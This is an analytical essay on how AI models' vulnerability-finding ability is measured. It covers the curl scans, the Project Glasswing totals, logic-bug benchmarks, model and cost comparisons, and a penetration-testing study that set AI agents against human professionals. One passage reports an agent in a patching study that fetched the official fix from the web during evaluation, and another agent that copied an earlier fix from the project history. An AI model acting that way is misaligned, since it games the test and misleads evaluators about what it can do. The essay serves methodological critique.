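| Vidoc Security | The file, divided into chunks | 6 of 6 runs | 3 of 6 runs, all with Opus 4.6 |
| David and Gervais | The file, with one report allowed per agent | 4 of 9 runs | 0 of 9 runs |

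The tests differed in effort as well as in the models used. David and Gervais spent about $3.40 per attempt on GPT-5.5 and $4.90 on Claude, compared with up to $30 per file at Vidoc. Their agents could submit only one finding each, and the most common failure was settling too early on other suspicious code. Vidoc's agents avoided this problem because each examined its own chunk while other agents examined the rest.

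Narrowing the code given to a model can greatly affect whether it finds a bug. Kimi K2 identified the FreeBSD bug every time when Fort gave it only the relevant function, but never when David and Gervais gave it the whole files. David and Gervais write that their results do not refute Anthropic's account, because Anthropic used many more runs. By the same reasoning, they do not show that the older models would fail with more runs.

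### One confirmed vulnerability in curl

The curl scan is a rarer kind of evidence because it used Mythos Preview itself and curl's maintainers judged the findings. In *Mythos finds a curl vulnerability* (2026), Daniel Stenberg, curl's lead developer, says he accepted an offer of access to the model but never received it. Someone with access ran the scan instead and sent him the report on May 6.

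The report covered 178,000 lines of code and listed five "confirmed" vulnerabilities. After several hours of work, curl's security team accepted one, of low severity. Of the other four, three were false positives that described behavior already documented, and one was a bug but not a vulnerability. Epoch AI later counted all four as false positives, which is slightly too harsh because one was a real bug. The report also described about twenty bugs that it did not class as vulnerabilities, and Stenberg found hardly any mistakes among those.

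Other AI tools had already checked the same code. Over the previous eight to ten months, reports from AISLE, ZeroPath and OpenAI's Codex Security had led to 200 to 300 bug fixes, including fixes for probably a dozen or more published vulnerabilities. Stenberg saw no evidence that Mythos Preview found more, or more advanced, problems than these tools had, and he called the hype around it "primarily marketing". He added that there were easier bugs to find when the earlier tools were used, and that the model might do better on other software.

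His result could mean that Mythos Preview is no better than the earlier tools, or that the earlier tools left few bugs to find. The scan alone can't distinguish between these explanations. Suppose a program has 100 bugs, and the first tool finds 80, which the developers fix. If a second tool is just as good, with an 80% chance of finding each remaining bug, it will find about 16 of the remaining 20. If it is much better, with a 95% chance, it will find about 19. Either way, it will look far worse than the first tool, and the difference between 16 and 19 is small enough to be luck.

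Later releases count heavily against the idea that curl had few bugs left. Arghire (2026) reports in *25-Year-Old Vulnerability Patched in Curl* that the next release fixed 18 vulnerabilities, a record for curl. One had been in the code since 2001, so it was there when Mythos Preview scanned the code. The following release fixed nine more. According to Stenberg (2026), in *Twenty-two pending curl vulnerabilities*, the release planned for October 14 would fix another 22, including one of high severity, a rating curl had used only twice since 2021. That makes 49 vulnerabilities in three releases, of which Mythos Preview's scan had found one. Some of the others may have entered the code after May, but it is unlikely that most did.

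This doesn't prove Stenberg right, because the scan may have been small. He doesn't give its cost or the number of runs. The notes in the report describe agents reading files and rechecking their findings against the source, but don't mention running curl. The agents in Anthropic's own searches could run the program and test their guesses. The later bugs came from many researchers using many models over several months. Epoch AI infers that earlier tools had found everything in curl that Mythos Preview could have found. It is at least as likely that a longer search with the same model would have found some of the 48 others.

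To distinguish between the explanations, researchers could run Mythos Preview and the earlier tools on two old versions of curl, one from before the AI tools arrived in 2025 and the one that Mythos Preview scanned in May 2026. Each tool would run several times on each version, with a matched budget. If Mythos Preview is no better, it and the earlier tools should find similar numbers of bugs in each version. If it is better and the earlier tools had already found the bugs within reach, it should find clearly more bugs than they do in the 2025 version, with a much smaller lead in the 2026 one.

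The bugs discovered since May would be a good set to check a model's findings against when testing the newer version. curl publishes which versions each vulnerability affects, so the researchers could tell which of these bugs were already present. A model released in April also cannot have seen their fixes in training. Contamination would be a bigger worry with the 2025 version, because the fixes for its bugs have been public longer.

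### The totals from Project Glasswing

In its May 22 update on Project Glasswing, the limited-access program for Mythos Preview, Anthropic reported that about 50 partners had together found more than 10,000 high- or critical-severity vulnerabilities in their software. The update does not give the number that had been checked. Cloudflare, an internet infrastructure company, found 400 of the vulnerabilities and considered its false-positive rate better than that of human testers, but the update does not give the rate.

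Anthropic gives much more detail about its own scans of more than 1,000 open-source projects:

| Stage | Findings |
|---|---|
| All findings | 23,019 |
| Rated high or critical by Mythos Preview | 6,202 |
| Of those, checked by outside security firms or, in a few cases, Anthropic | 1,752 |
| Confirmed as real | 1,587 |
| Confirmed as real and high or critical | 1,094 |

People had checked 28% of the 6,202 findings that the model rated as serious. Based on the share of these that were confirmed, Anthropic expects nearly 3,900 of the 6,202 to be real and serious. This estimate assumes the unchecked findings are as likely to be real and serious as the checked ones. If reviewers began with the most promising reports and only 40% of the rest are real and serious, the total would be about 2,900. Anthropic could have avoided this doubt by having reviewers check a random sample.

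Anthropic estimates that maintainers had by then patched 75 of the 530 serious bugs it had reported. Most of the reports were recent, and some maintainers had asked the company to slow down because they needed more time to write fixes.

A later batch of reports to curl shows how much these totals depend on who checks them. In November, an Anthropic service called OSS-Scanner sent curl 45 claimed vulnerabilities. Stenberg, who does not know which model the service uses, reports in *curl on OSS-Scanner* that 41 described real problems, but the maintainers accepted only five as vulnerabilities and classed the other 36 as ordinary bugs. The precision was 91% if any real defect counts and 11% if only vulnerabilities do. curl had recently raised its standard for what counts as a low-severity vulnerability, so the second figure would have been somewhat higher a few months earlier.

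### Why more discoveries do not prove a better model

Epoch AI looked for the effect of Mythos Preview in public records. It counted high- and critical-severity CVE entries from 21 organizations, drawing on companies that had used the model through Project Glasswing. The count was 142% above the 2025 baseline in April 2026 and 262% above it in May.

The timing fits a large improvement in the model, but spending also jumped in the same months. Anthropic had committed up to $100 million in credits to the project, enough for 5,000 searches the size of the one it ran on OpenBSD, and OpenAI was paying for similar work through its Daybreak program. If an older model found serious bugs at a constant cost per bug, a company could match May's figure by spending 3.6 times as much on it. Bugs get harder to find as a search goes on, so the company would actually have to spend more than that. But AI had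 probably never searched much of this code thoroughly, so there were probably plenty of easy bugs at the start.

Lbath and colleagues' figure for all CVE entries in 2026, 2.3 times the 2025 level, is close to the 2.4 times that Epoch AI found for April. The two figures cover different severities and periods, so one can't simply be subtracted from the other, but they suggest that some of the rise would have happened without Mythos Preview. Some of the April entries probably also describe bugs that people found before the model's release, since it takes time to write and publish a fix.

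Firefox is a useful case because Anthropic's update compares Mythos Preview with a named earlier model. Mozilla fixed 271 vulnerabilities in Firefox 150 while testing Mythos Preview, more than ten times as many as it had found in Firefox 148 with Opus 4.6. The earlier search should have made the later one harder, as at curl, so the tenfold increase may understate how much better the new model is. But the increase may overstate the improvement if Mozilla or Anthropic put far more runs or staff time into the second search. The update does not report the effort put into either search, so readers cannot tell which effect was larger.

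Epoch AI reaches a similar conclusion from the evidence as a whole. It considers Mythos Preview a clear advance in writing exploits, about seven months ahead of the previous trend, but finds it unclear how much better the model is at finding vulnerabilities on a fixed budget. It suspects that the advantage in discovery lies more in fewer false positives and better ranking of the results, which could matter a great deal because human checking makes up so much of the cost. However, the evidence for this advantage is largely the opinions of curl and Cloudflare, and a scan can also have few false positives because it reports only the most certain findings. Stenberg suspected this of the report he received.

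Running Opus 4.6 on OpenBSD and FFmpeg would help to answer the question, but two programs are a small sample. Anthropic could have picked 100 of its 1,000 open-source projects at random and searched each with both models on equal terms. Reviewers would then have judged the findings without knowing which model had produced them. Even at $10,000 per search, roughly what the FFmpeg search cost, the 200 searches would have cost $2 million, excluding the reviewers' time. That is 2% of the credits Anthropic had promised its partners.

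## Two late-2026 comparisons under one procedure

Anthropic did not report how older models did on the searches that made Mythos Preview famous. In December 2026 it published a smaller comparison of that kind, *Finding logic bugs without general-purpose bug oracles* (2026), which tested four methods with one model and then one method with nine models. Two weeks earlier, the security company Echo had compared models from three competing developers in a single scaffold. Using one procedure rules out many explanations for a difference in results, but it does not guarantee that every method or model got the same effort.

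### Four methods on 21 old bugs

A logic bug breaks an invariant, a rule that the software should follow. For example, a database might return the wrong rows for a valid query without crashing. A memory-error detector would not catch this bug.

Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s AI bug tests uncover previously undisclosed flaws* describes how the researchers tested Claude Mythos 5 on 21 logic bugs that became public between 2016 and 2026: nine in SQLite, eight in the image library image-png, and four in the compression tools zstd and Brotli. They gave the model the code from before each fix, ran the inputs it submitted on both the old and the fixed code, and counted the bug as found if the results differed.

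Each method got three runs per bug and could submit up to 1,000 inputs per run. A bug counted as found if at least one run succeeded, so a bug found three times counted the same as a bug found once.

In agentic code review, the model reads the code, forms guesses and tests them. In an informal correctness proof, it tries to argue in ordinary language that the code obeys its rules, and looks for places where the argument fails. The other two methods combine the model with older tools. One uses a fuzzer, and the other uses symbolic execution, which treats a program's inputs as unknowns and solves for values that would send the program down a chosen path.

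| Method | Blind: code only | Informed: code and the broken rule |
|---|---|---|
| Agentic code review | 11 of 21 | 20 of 21 |
| Informal correctness proofs | 8 of 21 | 21 of 21 |
| LLM-assisted fuzzing | 0 of 21 | 1 of 21 |
| LLM-driven symbolic execution | 0 of 21 | 2 of 21 confirmed |

Comparing the old and fixed code is a good oracle, but it is available only after somebody has fixed the bug. It also allows guessing, since a run that submitted 999 useless inputs and one good one would count as a success, though no maintainer would want to receive all 1,000. The researchers assumed that a successful input came from correct reasoning about the rule. Blind fuzzing had no successes, which gives this assumption some support because it suggests that inputs chosen with less thought rarely trigger these bugs by luck.

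### What the hint was worth

Telling the model the rule raised the number of bugs found from 11 to 20 with code review and from 8 to 21 with correctness proofs. The choice of method mattered far less, changing the count by at most three. If one company tested its product with the rule and another tested without it, the difference between their scores would mostly reflect whether the model was told the rule.

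Code review led in the blind setting and proofs led in the informed one, but both leads could easily be due to chance. Even if code review found all eight bugs that proofs found and three more, two equally good methods would produce a three-to-nothing split 25% of the time.

The size of the gain suggests that Mythos 5 could usually work out how to break a rule once it knew the rule, and that the hard part was noticing which rule to question. Anthropic's researchers similarly named "forming the hypothesis given only the source code" as a continuing challenge.

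Someone looking for unknown bugs doesn't have this hint, and trying every possible rule is expensive. Suppose a program has 200 plausible rules and breaks one of them, and each run costs $10. Three blind runs cost $30 and, at the rate in this test, have about a 52% chance of finding the bug. Three runs on each rule would almost certainly find it but would cost $6,000, so repeating the blind search would be a better first step.

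The purpose of some software makes the rule for what counts as a bug fairly obvious. The eBPF verifier in the Linux kernel exists to reject unsafe programs, so any unsafe program it accepts is evidence of a bug. Informal correctness proofs found more than 100 bugs in the verifier, as Help Net Security reports, and several dozen in the compiler for Rust, a language similarly meant to guarantee memory safety. Proofs found every bug in the informed setting, so they may work especially well on software whose purpose makes the rule obvious.

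Other hints can help as much. When Semgrep tested models on a known flaw, the open-weight model Qwen 3.6 identified the faulty function in one of eight attempts when given the whole file. When given only that function, it matched the best frontier models in six of eight attempts.

Instructions that would not usually count as hints can still make a large difference. Help Net Security's *AI vulnerability patching has a grading problem* (2026) covers a Northwestern University study of AI agents that fix security bugs. Telling the agents how to build and test the code raised their success rate on C and C++ bugs by 20 points. Patching differs from discovery, but an agent searching for bugs often has to build and run the program too.

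### How much effort went into the weaker methods

A fuzzer depends on quick feedback, and the researchers scored the inputs only after each run had ended. A fuzzer can easily try millions of inputs, but without an oracle it has no good way to choose 1,000 of them to submit. The poor results for fuzzing therefore do not show that fuzzers are bad at finding logic bugs.

An engineer could supply an oracle. For a database, the engineer could, for example, run each query on two engines and compare the answers. An engineer who knew the rule could also add a check that halts the program whenever the rule fails, like the debug assertion that helped Big Sleep in SQLite. Whether anybody did this kind of work matters more than the number of runs, which was the same for all four methods. Help Net Security's account omits the CPU-hours, the seeds and the time people spent setting up each tool.

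In the informed setting, the model identified 13 of the bugs by reading the code, but it confirmed only two of them with the symbolic execution engine. So the engine, or the way the model used it, limited the method's result. A specialist who knew the engine well might have confirmed more of the 13.

*Fuzzers vs. AI* (Groß, October 2026) shows how well a fuzzer can do after years of specialist work. It compared Big Sleep with Fuzzilli, a fuzzer that Google's Project Zero built for JavaScript engines. Both search new code in V8, Chrome's JavaScript engine, as part of Google's regular testing. From April to September 2026, Big Sleep found 45 vulnerabilities and Fuzzilli found 37.

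This near tie doesn't contradict Anthropic's result, because both of Google's systems report their bugs through a tool that sorts crashes, and logic bugs often cause no crash. Anthropic's conclusion that the simplest methods worked best is useful advice for someone with a strong model and little time to prepare tools. The study is much weaker evidence about what a fuzzing specialist could achieve with the same resources.

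### Nine models and the bugs they might remember

The researchers also compared nine models using blind code review. Claude Sonnet 4.5 found one of the 21 bugs, Claude Opus 4.5 found five, and Claude Mythos 5.2 found 15. If two models were equally good, a gap as large as the one between Opus 4.5 and Mythos 5.2 would appear less than 5% of the time, however much their discoveries overlapped. The same number of runs can still cost different amounts for different models.

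The newer models may have had another advantage, since many of the bugs were old enough to be in their training data. To check for contamination, the researchers asked each model about all 21 bugs without showing it the code. They also asked about made-up bugs to measure how often false recall occurred.

Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.5 recalled none of the real bugs. Claude Sonnet 5 recalled three, but it claimed to remember the made-up bugs about as often as the real ones, so it was probably guessing. Claude Opus 5 and later models recalled at least eight of the ten bugs that became public by the end of 2024, but at most one of the 11 that became public later. Such a sharp drop is hard to explain unless the models learned about the older bugs in training.

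The nine bugs that no model recognized are the best evidence that the newer models really are better. The last column of this table comes from subtraction.

| Model | All 21 bugs | The nine that no model recognized | The other 12 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sonnet 4.5 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Opus 4.5 | 5 | 1 | 4 |
| Mythos 5.2 | 15 | 5 | 10 |

Mythos 5.2 found 83% of the 12 bugs that at least one model recognized and 56% of the other nine. Memory could explain the difference, or the 12 may simply be easier. Opus 4.5 had recalled none of the bugs, yet it also did better on the 12, finding 33% of them and 11% of the nine.

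The models rank in the same order on the nine unrecognized bugs, but nine is too few to establish which is better. Even if Mythos 5.2 found the same bug as Opus 4.5 and four more, equally good models would split those four bugs four-to-nothing in one direction or the other 12.5% of the time.

A model can also benefit from training data that it cannot recite. If the data included the corrected version of a function many times, the model may pick out the faulty version as unusual, even if the data never described the bug. It is safer to test on bugs that became public after the model's training ended. *Will It Mythos?* (2026), a post on the personal blog *I've done some things*, tested models on nine bugs that Mythos had found and that the author believed came after every tested model's knowledge cutoff. However, the author kept only bugs that Claude Opus could identify when pointed straight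 at them, so the set leaves out any that were too hard for Opus even with that help.

Neither approach catches an agent that looks up the answer during the test. In the Northwestern study, one agent with web access fetched the official fix within its first four tool calls. Another searched the project's history, found an earlier related fix and reproduced it almost line for line. A report should therefore include the bug's publication date, the model's training cutoff, and whether the agent could reach the internet or the code's later history.

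Anthropic's benchmark runs turned up 316 distinct bugs besides the original 21, according to a language model that checked the findings and removed duplicates. Maintainers had already fixed or knew about 189 of them, and Anthropic was reporting the other 127. The scores out of 21 do not include any of the 316.

### One shared issue out of 121

Echo published its comparison on November 18. According to Infosecurity Magazine, Echo ran Claude Mythos 5.1, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and Z.ai's GLM-5.3 on two Java libraries and one JavaScript package. Each model ran once on each project, using the same scaffold and validation process. The nine runs produced 446 initial findings. After cleanup, Echo counted 121 distinct issues, of which 100 were each found by only one model, 20 by two, and one by all three.

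Echo then tested 55 findings that the models had rated high or critical, using automated attempts to trigger each flaw. Forty-two passed.

| Model | Total run time | Total model cost | Findings that passed | Model cost per pass |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 198 minutes | $303 | 25 | $12.12 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 24 minutes | $30 | 8 | $3.75 |
| GLM-5.3 | 174 minutes | $22 | 9 | $2.44 |

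Mythos 5.1 found the most vulnerabilities, but at nearly fourteen times the cost of GLM-5.3. For the same money, Echo could have run GLM-5.3 thirteen times on each project, and those runs together might have found more than Mythos 5.1 did in one. The costs also depend on Echo's access terms, so another customer could pay different amounts.

The ranking also depends on the choice of projects. Six of GPT-5.6 Sol's eight passes came from one of the Java libraries, where the other two models had one pass between them. On the other Java library, GLM-5.3 had six passes that both other models missed. A different third project could easily have changed the order of GPT-5.6 Sol and GLM-5.3.

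Results on a single type of bug can look different again. Semgrep's *We benchmarked A LOT of models, here’s how they compare to Mythos* tested models on one kind of access-control flaw in web applications. Recall was 13.9% for Mythos, 38.2% for Claude Opus 5 and 29.4% for GPT-5.6 Terra. Terra also had slightly better precision than Mythos and cost $2.84 a run. Semgrep sells code scanners, so it has some interest in showing that results depend on more than the choice of model.

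Passing Echo's test is weaker evidence than a maintainer's confirmation. In an interview for *Three AI Models Scanned the Same Code. Their Bug Lists Barely Overlapped* (Smith, 2026), Echo researcher Yuval Saggie said that 31 of the 55 findings kept their high or critical rating. Another 11 worked but did less damage than the model had claimed, and 13 did not work.

GLM-5.3 wrote the tests for all three models' findings. This is consistent but may not be fair, because a real bug would count as a failure if another model found it and GLM-5.3 could not work out how to trigger it. Echo could have checked for this by having each model write tests for the same sample of findings.

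Echo also did not test findings rated medium or low, so a model that rated its findings cautiously could lose credit for real bugs. This happened to Mythos 5.1 with one known flaw.

### How often a model disagrees with itself

The models' lists might barely overlap because the models have different abilities, or because every run takes a different path through the code. Saggie described a flaw in the JavaScript package that only Mythos 5.1 found. GPT-5.6 Sol read the faulty code but was looking for a different kind of attack. GLM-5.3 never opened that part, though it might have on a second run.

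Three runs of one model could produce much the same pattern as Echo's three models. Suppose a program has 100 bugs and each run has a 10% chance of finding each of them. Three runs would find about 27 distinct bugs on average. About 24 of these would appear in only one run, and usually none would appear in all three.

Contrast Security measured this variation on real code. The company sells tools that monitor running applications and recommends combining such tools with AI scanners, so it benefits if AI scanners look unreliable. According to SC Media, Contrast ran one AI scanner three times on the same 50,000 lines of code, and its findings matched across runs only about 17% of the time. Claude Security, a product based on Claude Opus 4.7, reached 25% over three scans of the same code. Some recurring findings had different severity ratings between scans.

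If the 17% is the share of all distinct findings that appeared in all three scans, three runs of a single model should share about 21 issues out of 121. Echo's three models shared only one of their 121. This is some evidence, though not strong, that the models look for different things. Contrast used different code and a different scaffold, and either company may have been stricter about counting two reports as the same bug. GPT-5.6 Sol also stopped after 24 minutes, and a short list from one model limits how many issues all three can share.

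Groß shows how much the measured overlap can depend on the method. Only 25% of the vulnerabilities that Big Sleep and Fuzzilli reported in production overlapped. In separate experiments that tested which vulnerabilities reported since 2023 each system could find, the overlap was about 60%. One likely reason for the difference is that once developers fix a bug that one system reported, the other can no longer find it.

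Echo could have separated the two explanations by running each model three times on each project. If two runs of one model share many more bugs than two runs of different models, the models differ. If the overlap is about the same, most of the disagreement comes from chance. Echo's nine runs cost $355 in total, so two more rounds would have cost about $710.

Saggie advises trying another model on the same code because it will probably find bugs that the first one missed. That is likely true, but running the first model again would probably find some of those bugs too, and only the repeated runs could show which is the better use of the money.

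### Bugs per run and validated bugs per dollar

Contrast also scanned 1.8 million lines of code with Claude Sonnet 4.6 for $315 and got 3,560 findings. It estimated that having an engineer who earns $150,000 a year spend half an hour on each finding would cost $128,000, about 400 times as much as the scan. The half hour is an assumption, and a company would normally filter the findings first. But the estimate works out to about $36 per finding, which is enough to show how the cost of triage can change a ranking.

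If a search costs *M* in model use and produces *F* findings for people to check at a cost of *t* each, and *V* of them are real vulnerabilities, then

cost per validated bug = (M + F × t) / V

A test by Hacktron, which sells an automated code scanner, provides numbers for this formula. Hacktron had eight models search for two vulnerabilities that its researchers had already found in oauth2-proxy, a program that controls logins to web applications. This table compares two of the models over ten runs each and adds Contrast's price for checking.

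| Per run | Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | GPT-5.4 |
|---|---|---|
| Known bugs found, out of 2 | 1.9 | 1.1 |
| Model cost | $3.70 | $12 |
| Model cost per known bug | $1.95 | $10.91 |
| Findings to check | 264 | 30 |
| Cost of checking at $36 each | $9,504 | $1,080 |
| Total cost per known bug | About $5,000 | About $990 |

Flash Lite finds more bugs than GPT-5.4 per run and per dollar of model use. When triage is included, though, each bug costs five times as much to find with Flash Lite, because people have many more findings to read. GPT-5.4 becomes cheaper per bug once checking a finding costs more than about eight cents.

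These totals are higher than Hacktron's actual product would produce, because the company did not run the step that normally filters the findings. Every finding except the two known bugs was also counted as false, though some may have been real. Flash Lite may also have had an advantage, because Hacktron often used it while developing its prompts.

The per-bug figures also count the same two bugs in every run, but a customer needs to find each bug only once. Flash Lite found both bugs in about 90% of its runs, and one run with triage costs about $9,500. Five runs of GPT-5.4 would cost at most $5,460 and, if the runs are independent, would have about a 92% chance of finding both. GPT-5.4 is still cheaper, but by less than a factor of two.

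Hacktron argues that running a small model many times is better value than running a large one once, and its numbers support this if only model costs are counted. Twenty runs of GPT-5.4 nano would cost $56 and have an 88% chance of finding the harder of the two bugs for that model, while one run of Claude Opus 4.6 costs $79. But the twenty runs would also produce up to 1,560 findings, compared with 260 from Opus. Many would be duplicates, which software can remove cheaply. The rest would need checking, so the small model's advantage depends on a good filter.

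Triage can also narrow the relative gap in cost without reversing it, and the gap narrows further as checking gets more expensive. In Echo's test, Mythos 5.1 cost five times as much per pass as GLM-5.3. If having a person check each finding that passed cost another $36, the totals would be about $48 and $38 per pass, and Mythos 5.1 would cost only 25% more.

All of these rankings depend on what counts as a validated bug. In the V8 comparison, Big Sleep led Fuzzilli 441 to 316 when Groß counted every report. Among only the reports labeled as vulnerabilities, Fuzzilli led 178 to 95. After Groß removed duplicates and reports that led to no fix, Big Sleep led again, 45 to 37. Groß did not give a cost per bug for either system, because Google has done little to make Big Sleep efficient and has not tuned either one for cost.

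## Human experts as the baseline

Anthropic and Echo compared AI models with one another. Companies also claim that AI finds vulnerabilities faster than human experts, or finds ones that experts missed. To check such a claim, readers need to know who the experts were, how long they worked and what they found.

*Comparing AI Agents to Cybersecurity Professionals in Real-World Penetration Testing* (Lin, Jones and colleagues, 2025) recorded most of this for ten professionals and several AI agents that searched the same university network. The models used, such as GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4, are well behind those of late 2026, so the study is now more useful for its method than for its ranking.

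### Ten professionals and ARTEMIS

The network had about 8,000 machines in everyday use. The researchers recruited through word of mouth, security communities and professional organizations, and chose ten participants based on a questionnaire about their experience. Seven had already found vulnerabilities with CVE entries. The researchers gave each participant a flat $2,000 and four days of access, and asked them to work at least ten hours. Participants used a virtual machine running Kali Linux, a version of Linux that comes with hacking tools, and the researchers recorded their screens and commands.

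The agents used the same kind of virtual machine. The researchers built one of the agents, ARTEMIS, as a scaffold in which a supervisor model keeps a list of tasks and starts sub-agents to work on them. A triage module tries to reproduce each finding before submitting it. One version of ARTEMIS ran on GPT-5 throughout. The other rotated its supervisor among five models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, and ran its sub-agents on Claude Sonnet 4.

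A penetration test covers a wider range of problems than a search of source code. All nine valid findings from the mixed-model version seem to have involved weak settings, missing or default passwords, or outdated software, though a few professionals found flaws in the code of the university's own applications. The study is therefore only limited evidence about whether professionals or AI systems would find more unknown bugs in software like OpenBSD.

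Each valid finding earned 1 to 8 points for severity, plus points for how hard it was to detect and exploit. If someone confirmed a flaw without exploiting it, the researchers awarded the detection points but subtracted a fifth of the exploitation points.

| Rank | Entrant | Submissions | Valid | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Professional | 13 | 13 | 111.4 |
| 2 | ARTEMIS, mixed models | 11 | 9 | 95.2 |
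| 3 | Professional | 8 | 8 | 90.0 |
| 4 | Professional | 13 | 13 | 85.8 |
| 7 | ARTEMIS, GPT-5 | 11 | 6 | 53.2 |
| 11 | Codex, GPT-5 | 7 | 4 | 38.6 |
| 14 | CyAgent, Claude Sonnet 4 | 7 | 4 | 23.6 |
| 15 | CyAgent, GPT-5 | 5 | 4 | 19.4 |
| Others | Seven professionals | 3 to 7 | 3 to 7 | 25.4 to 68.4 |

ARTEMIS's second place depends on the scoring rules. Two professionals had more valid findings, and one of them came fourth because most of that person's findings were confirmed but not exploited. The fourth-place score also seems to be wrong, since it uses 64 severity points, while the severities in the paper's list of findings add up to 72. With 72, this person would have trailed ARTEMIS by only 1.4 points. If the scoring had also not deducted detection points for unexploited findings, this person would have come second, with 105 points to ARTEMIS's 98.

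ARTEMIS had many more false positives than the human professionals. Its two versions made 22 submissions, including six false positives and one duplicate, while the ten professionals made 71, including one false positive and one duplicate. In one case ARTEMIS reported that a default password worked because the server had returned "200 OK", but the server had only sent ARTEMIS back to the login page.

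Some misses had more to do with tools than with skill. Eight of the ten professionals found a way to take over Windows machines through a graphical web page. ARTEMIS handled the page badly and did not report the vulnerability. But both versions of ARTEMIS broke into an old server that the professionals' browsers refused to open because its encryption was so outdated. ARTEMIS used a command-line tool that can skip the encryption check.

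### Whether the contest was equal

Both versions of ARTEMIS ran for 16 hours, and Lin and colleagues scored only the first ten to match the professionals' time. But ARTEMIS ran an average of 2.8 sub-agents at once, with a peak of eight, so its ten hours contained roughly 28 hours of sub-agent work. The professionals could leave a scan running in the background, but they had to follow up leads one at a time. One of the best of them noted a vulnerable directory server but never came back to it.

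The professionals had advantages too. They could rest and think between sessions, and the winner had done a lot of reconnaissance before receiving the virtual machine. But they kept submitting findings throughout their ten hours, which suggests they would have found more in the one or two weeks a normal penetration test takes.

It is also unclear whether the professionals worked without AI. Their instructions neither allow nor forbid AI assistants, and many people in the field had access to one by September 2025. The screen recordings could show whether the professionals used one.

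A bigger worry is that the scored runs may have used a version of ARTEMIS that its developers had improved after studying an expert's attack on the same network. In an appendix, Lin and colleagues compare an ARTEMIS run with the work of one of the strongest professionals, and write that they used this analysis to design a second version of the scaffold. They do not say whether the scored runs used that version.

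The comparison with other scaffolds was less equal than the one with people. Codex, OpenAI's coding scaffold, stopped in under 20 minutes and CyAgent in under two hours. Claude Code and MAPTA refused the task, and Incalmo got stuck early. ARTEMIS's sub-agents are modified copies of Codex, so part of its advantage over Codex comes from starting more of them and continuing for longer. Thirty separate Codex runs would have fitted into ten hours and might have closed some of the gap. On Cybench, a set of hacking challenges, GPT-5 scored 48.6% in ARTEMIS and 45.9% in CyAgent, a difference that Lin and colleagues attribute to chance.

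### What ten people can support

The mixed-model version of ARTEMIS outscored nine of the ten professionals. The ten were not a random sample, and Lin and colleagues acknowledge that the study was too small for proper statistical tests. Even if the sample had been random, the 95% confidence interval for the share of such professionals this version would beat would run from about 55% to nearly 100%.

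A more serious limit is that each version of ARTEMIS ran only once. Lin and colleagues attribute the gap between the two versions to the models' knowledge of security. Yet if both versions were equally likely to make a valid submission, a gap as large as 9 valid submissions out of 11 against 6 out of 11 would appear more than a third of the time. The GPT-5 version beat half the professionals, but one of them by only 0.2 points. Ten runs of the mixed-model version would have cost about $9,400, less than half what the researchers paid the professionals, and would have shown how much its score varies.

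A follow-up experiment gives some idea of this variation. Lin and colleagues chose four vulnerabilities that people had found and ARTEMIS had missed, and gave the GPT-5 version one attempt at each vulnerability at each of five hint levels. It succeeded in eight of the 20 attempts and found every vulnerability at least once. But it found one of them with a medium hint and with only the machine's address, yet missed it with the strongest hint, which luck probably explains better than the hints do.

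The professionals also differed greatly in which vulnerabilities they found. Together they found 49 distinct ones. Two were reported by most of the professionals, but nearly all the others were each found by only one or two people. So one expert missing a vulnerability is weak evidence that another expert would miss it.

### The $18 hour

In their abstract, Lin and colleagues write that ARTEMIS came second, and that certain versions cost $18 an hour against $60 for a professional. The $18 version came seventh, and the version that came second cost $59 an hour. The $60 figure is an average US salary divided by working hours, without overheads. The study's flat fee comes to $200 an hour for ten hours of work.

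This table assumes that ARTEMIS spent money evenly over its 16 hours.

| Entrant | Cost of ten hours | Valid findings | Cost per valid finding |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARTEMIS, GPT-5 | $182 | 6 | $30 |
| ARTEMIS, mixed models | $590 | 9 | $66 |
| Average professional, at the salary rate | $600 | 6.9 | $87 |
| Average professional, at the study's fee | $2,000 | 6.9 | $290 |

At the salary rate, the two professionals with 13 findings cost $46 per finding, less than the mixed-model version. The table also leaves out the team member who watched every agent run, ready to stop it if it endangered the live network. Counting that person's time at $30 an hour would raise the mixed-model version's cost to $99 per finding, above the average professional's. A company testing an isolated copy of its network might not need anyone to watch.

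### What a human baseline should state

*STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a reporting standard for tests of chemical and biological risks from AI, includes items on human baselines that apply just as well to security. Developers should state the number of participants, their qualifications and how they were recruited. They should also give statistics on how participants performed, describe the resources participants had, and report any differences between the human and AI tests. A developer without a human baseline should explain why and offer another point of reference, such as expert judgment.

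In vulnerability research, pay and familiarity with the target matter as well.

| Fact | Why it matters for finding vulnerabilities | In the ARTEMIS study |
|---|---|---|
| Expertise | A good tester of websites may be a poor reader of kernel code | Certificates, past discoveries and self-ratings for each person |
| Incentives | A flat fee gives no reward for one more bug, while a bounty does | Flat $2,000 |
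| Tools | An expert with a fuzzer or an AI assistant is a different baseline from one with a text editor | Kali Linux; no stated rule on AI assistants |
| Time | Only hours spent on the target count, not the months a project lasted | About ten hours over four days |
| Familiarity | Someone who knows the code needs less time but may share its developers' assumptions | Early reconnaissance by one person; otherwise not stated |

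### A bug's age

News of an AI discovery often includes the bug's age, such as 27 years for the OpenBSD flaw and 16 for the one in FFmpeg. The implied baseline is every expert who could have found the bug in that time. In *The day after the zero-days*, Provos (2026) writes that he committed the faulty OpenBSD code in November 1998. He had already found a flaw in another network protocol by then, so even a capable security researcher could make this mistake. But a bug's age does not show how many people later checked the code for security flaws, or for how long. If one expert had read the file for two hours every three years, it would have received 18 hours of expert attention in 27 years.

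A bug's age also reflects only experts' failures, because developers fix the bugs that experts find. A list of very old bugs will therefore always consist of bugs that nobody reported.

Some flaws may have been found earlier by people who didn't report them. The Decoder's *AI turns patches into working exploits in 30 minutes* describes how the security analyst Himanshu Anand reported a flaw in an online store and learned that he was the eleventh person to do so in six weeks. He asks how many others had found it and said nothing. The same article mentions a Linux flaw dating from 2017 that a one-hour AI scan found. Comparing that hour with the flaw's nine years would set the running time of one successful scan against elapsed time, not against the time people spent searching.

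### A flaw that Forescout's analysts had missed

A company that has searched the same code by hand could offer a better baseline. In 2026, the security company Forescout tested eight models on an old version of OpenNDS, which provides login pages for public Wi-Fi networks. Its staff had already analyzed this version and found several vulnerabilities. In one run, Claude Opus 4.6 found a serious flaw they had missed. Rik Ferguson, a Forescout vice president, told Infosecurity Magazine that widely available models were "exceeding human capability".

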